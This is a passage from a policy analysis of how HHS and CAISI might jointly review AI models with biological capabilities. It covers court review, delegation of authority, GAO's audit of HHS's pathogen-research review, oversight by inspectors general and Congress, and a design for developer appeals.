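| Both must object | 7.2 | 10 |

The shared-test row is still based on independent false alarms, which could occur if HHS objects for reasons that have little to do with the score. With independent false alarms, the second approval delays about 94 safe models for each extra dangerous one it catches. If a faulty test also caused some of the false alarms, the agencies would tend to object to the same safe models, and fewer than 186 would be delayed.

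HHS could make its judgement more independent by paying a national laboratory to retest some of the models. The laboratory would have to write its own tasks, since reusing the original ones would repeat any mistakes in them. EPA and the federal road-safety agency struck a reasonable balance between cooperation and independence when they wrote a joint rule for cars. According to Freeman and Rossi, the two agencies pooled data and examined each other's methods of estimating costs and benefits, but each kept its own model.

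### When could a court review the decision?

A developer would have little to challenge in court under the present voluntary system. Courts generally review an agency's action only when it is final and has legal consequences, and a CAISI report doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model. A memorandum between HHS and Commerce would rarely give a developer grounds to sue either. Freeman and Rossi note that courts review such agreements only to the extent that they impose obligations or settle someone's rights.

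Courts can review advice if it has enough force in practice. Federal agencies must consult wildlife officials before taking actions that could harm endangered species. The Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that landowners could challenge one of the officials' opinions, which was advisory in theory but had a "powerful coercive effect". If NIH withheld grants from every laboratory whose model HHS had called a grave hazard, a university could challenge the hazard assessment on similar grounds.

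If a law allowed the government to block models, courts would mostly ask whether the agency had considered the right factors and explained its decision. Agreement between two agencies wouldn't help much. Freeman and Rossi point to a 2009 case in which the Supreme Court appeared to review a joint rule by EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers as it would any other rule. They also describe a highway project that could not be saved by the approval of Tennessee and local authorities in Memphis, because nothing showed that the transport secretary had given parkland the special weight the law required.

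Freeman and Rossi still expect joint decisions to hold up better in court, because agencies that work closely together usually build a stronger record. The university's case might be an exception. Its lawyers would open by quoting CAISI's description of the capability as "weak", and the government would have to explain why a weak capability justified stopping the release. HHS and CAISI should therefore write that explanation together before anyone sues. They could no longer count on a court to defer to their reading of the law, since the Supreme Court ended the main doctrine of deference in 2024.

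Judges would have less say over a president's decision. Courts cannot review the president's final decisions on foreign investment, according to the Congressional Research Service, but they can review the procedure leading up to them. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that a Chinese-owned company should have seen the unclassified evidence against it and had a chance to reply before the president ordered it to sell its wind farms. Congress could limit review of decisions about AI models in the same way, but developers would probably still have some right to see the unclassified evidence.

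A member of the public would find it much harder to challenge a decision to clear a model, or a failure to test one. Courts can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires, but no law requires CAISI to test biological models.

### Could one agency hand the decision to another?

An agency with the power to block models might be tempted to hand that power to someone else. For example, CAISI could promise to follow HHS's hazard assessment automatically, or base its decision solely on a company's test score. The main warning against this is *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many cases about agencies.

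The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to rivals, but let state commissions decide where some of those requirements would apply. The requirements left to the states covered switching for ordinary customers and certain dedicated lines, according to a Department of Justice brief. The law neither allowed nor forbade the FCC to share its authority this way. The court struck the arrangement down, and *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (Stephenson, 2023) credits the opinion with bringing order to a confused area of law.

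Under the court's rule, an agency can usually delegate decisions to its own staff, but it needs some sign of approval from Congress to delegate them to an outside body. It can still get facts and advice from outsiders. A national laboratory or Scale AI could therefore run the tests, and HHS could advise on the hazard, as long as CAISI made the final decision. CAISI should be able to show that it sometimes disagrees with the advice, or at least that it has considered the advice.

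The case was about state commissions, so it is less clear how strictly a court would treat a transfer from one federal agency to another. Congress could avoid the question by naming HHS in the law and specifying whether its assessment is binding. For now the issue is mostly theoretical, because neither agency has any power over releases that it could transfer.

### What auditors found in HHS's pathogen review

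HHS has already run a review in which one group gives advice and another decides. The group that ASPR convenes under the 2017 framework only makes recommendations. The agency funding the research decides whether to pay for it, sets the conditions and enforces them. HHS officials told auditors the National Security Council had concluded that only the funding agency could legally make that decision.

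GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) measured the review against five elements of good oversight: the ability to perform reviews, transparency, technical expertise, independence and enforcement authority. It found shortcomings in the ability to perform reviews and in transparency. The review group can review only what a funding agency sends it, and in the five years to September 2022 it received three proposals, all from NIH.

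Funding agencies had to refer research that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but HHS had never defined the phrase. One expert told GAO that it could mean anything from more likely than not to certain. NIH officials considered the criteria clear, while HHS and CDC officials admitted that they were subjective. The NIH institute that funds most of this research had instructed staff in its own guidance to refer doubtful cases.

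A joint review could easily have the same problem. If developers or NIH decided which models were worrying enough to send, HHS and CAISI could review those models very well and never see another that also needed review. GAO's finding is a good reason to let the reviewers request models themselves and to give examples of what to refer.

HHS also kept the group's membership secret, so GAO couldn't determine whether the group had the right experts. The chair said this protected members' privacy, and officials described threats against staff whom people associated with such research. That is a serious reason to withhold names, but GAO said HHS could still publish the members' qualifications and explain how they applied the criteria. CAISI and HHS could do the same for their reviewers.

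The record on enforcement was better. NIH funded two of the three projects with conditions that matched the group's recommendations. The group found the third acceptable with extra precautions, and NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that didn't involve enhanced pathogens. Three cases are too few to show that nonbinding advice usually works. In all three, the adviser and the funder also belonged to the same department, and a private developer has less reason to follow such advice.

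A federal advisory board on biosecurity reached some similar conclusions in January 2023. Its draft report recommended clearer definitions and specified responsibilities for researchers and their institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). HHS neither accepted nor rejected GAO's recommendations to define the phrase and publish more about the review. Both were still open in March 2025, when GAO last updated their status on its website.

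### Who would watch both departments?

Each large department has an inspector general, who audits its work and investigates misconduct. HHS's inspector general could examine the hazard assessments, and the Commerce Department's could examine the tests. Neither could reverse a decision. If a mistake occurred in passing results between the departments, each inspector general might assume the other was responsible for investigating it. The two could agree in advance to audit the review together, or GAO could audit it, since it can examine both departments.

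Such audits do find problems. Fera (2023) reported in *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research* that HHS's inspector general had separately told NIH to improve its oversight of research on potential pandemic pathogens. But an inspector general's independence has limits. President Trump dismissed HHS's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

Oversight in Congress is even more divided. GAO sent its pathogen report to nine committees, four in the Senate and five in the House. The list was probably so long because a COVID-19 relief law had called for the work. Yet it included neither the House Science Committee, which handled the bill on CAISI, nor the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the Commerce Department. HHS could tell its committees that CAISI's test was poor while CAISI told other committees that HHS had misread it.

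The agencies could make this harder by sending every committee the same annual report, signed by both. It could list how many models they had reviewed, how long each review took, how often they disagreed and which agency prevailed. It could leave out developers' names and dangerous details.

### How could a developer appeal?

A developer that disagreed with a finding would need to know which part to challenge. If CAISI had set up the model wrongly, the agency could repeat the test with the developer's help. If HHS had misjudged the virus, different pathogen experts could review the assessment, provided secrecy didn't keep the developer from learning the reasons for it. The university in the example would gain nothing from a new test, because its model's score was already low. It would do better to dispute the claim that a new vaccine would take six months.

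The people who made a decision shouldn't hear the appeal. In workplace safety, one federal agency writes and enforces the rules, and a separate commission hears employers' challenges. Freeman and Rossi treat this as a case where Congress had good reason to separate the two bodies. A small panel of biologists and AI evaluators from outside HHS and CAISI could hear appeals in a review of AI models, although it would compete with both agencies for scarce experts.

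Appeals would also let some dangerous models through. In the earlier example with independent mistakes, the two agencies would stop about 186 safe models and 19 dangerous ones. Suppose every developer appeals, and the panel releases 80% of the safe models and 10% of the dangerous ones. The number of safe models blocked would fall from about 186 to about 37, but the number of dangerous models released would rise from 0.8 to 2.7.

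Developers would appeal only against objections, so a panel that heard only their appeals would never correct a mistaken clearance. HHS and CAISI should therefore be able to appeal too. If CAISI cleared the university's model over HHS's objection, HHS could ask the panel to review the case before the university published the weights.
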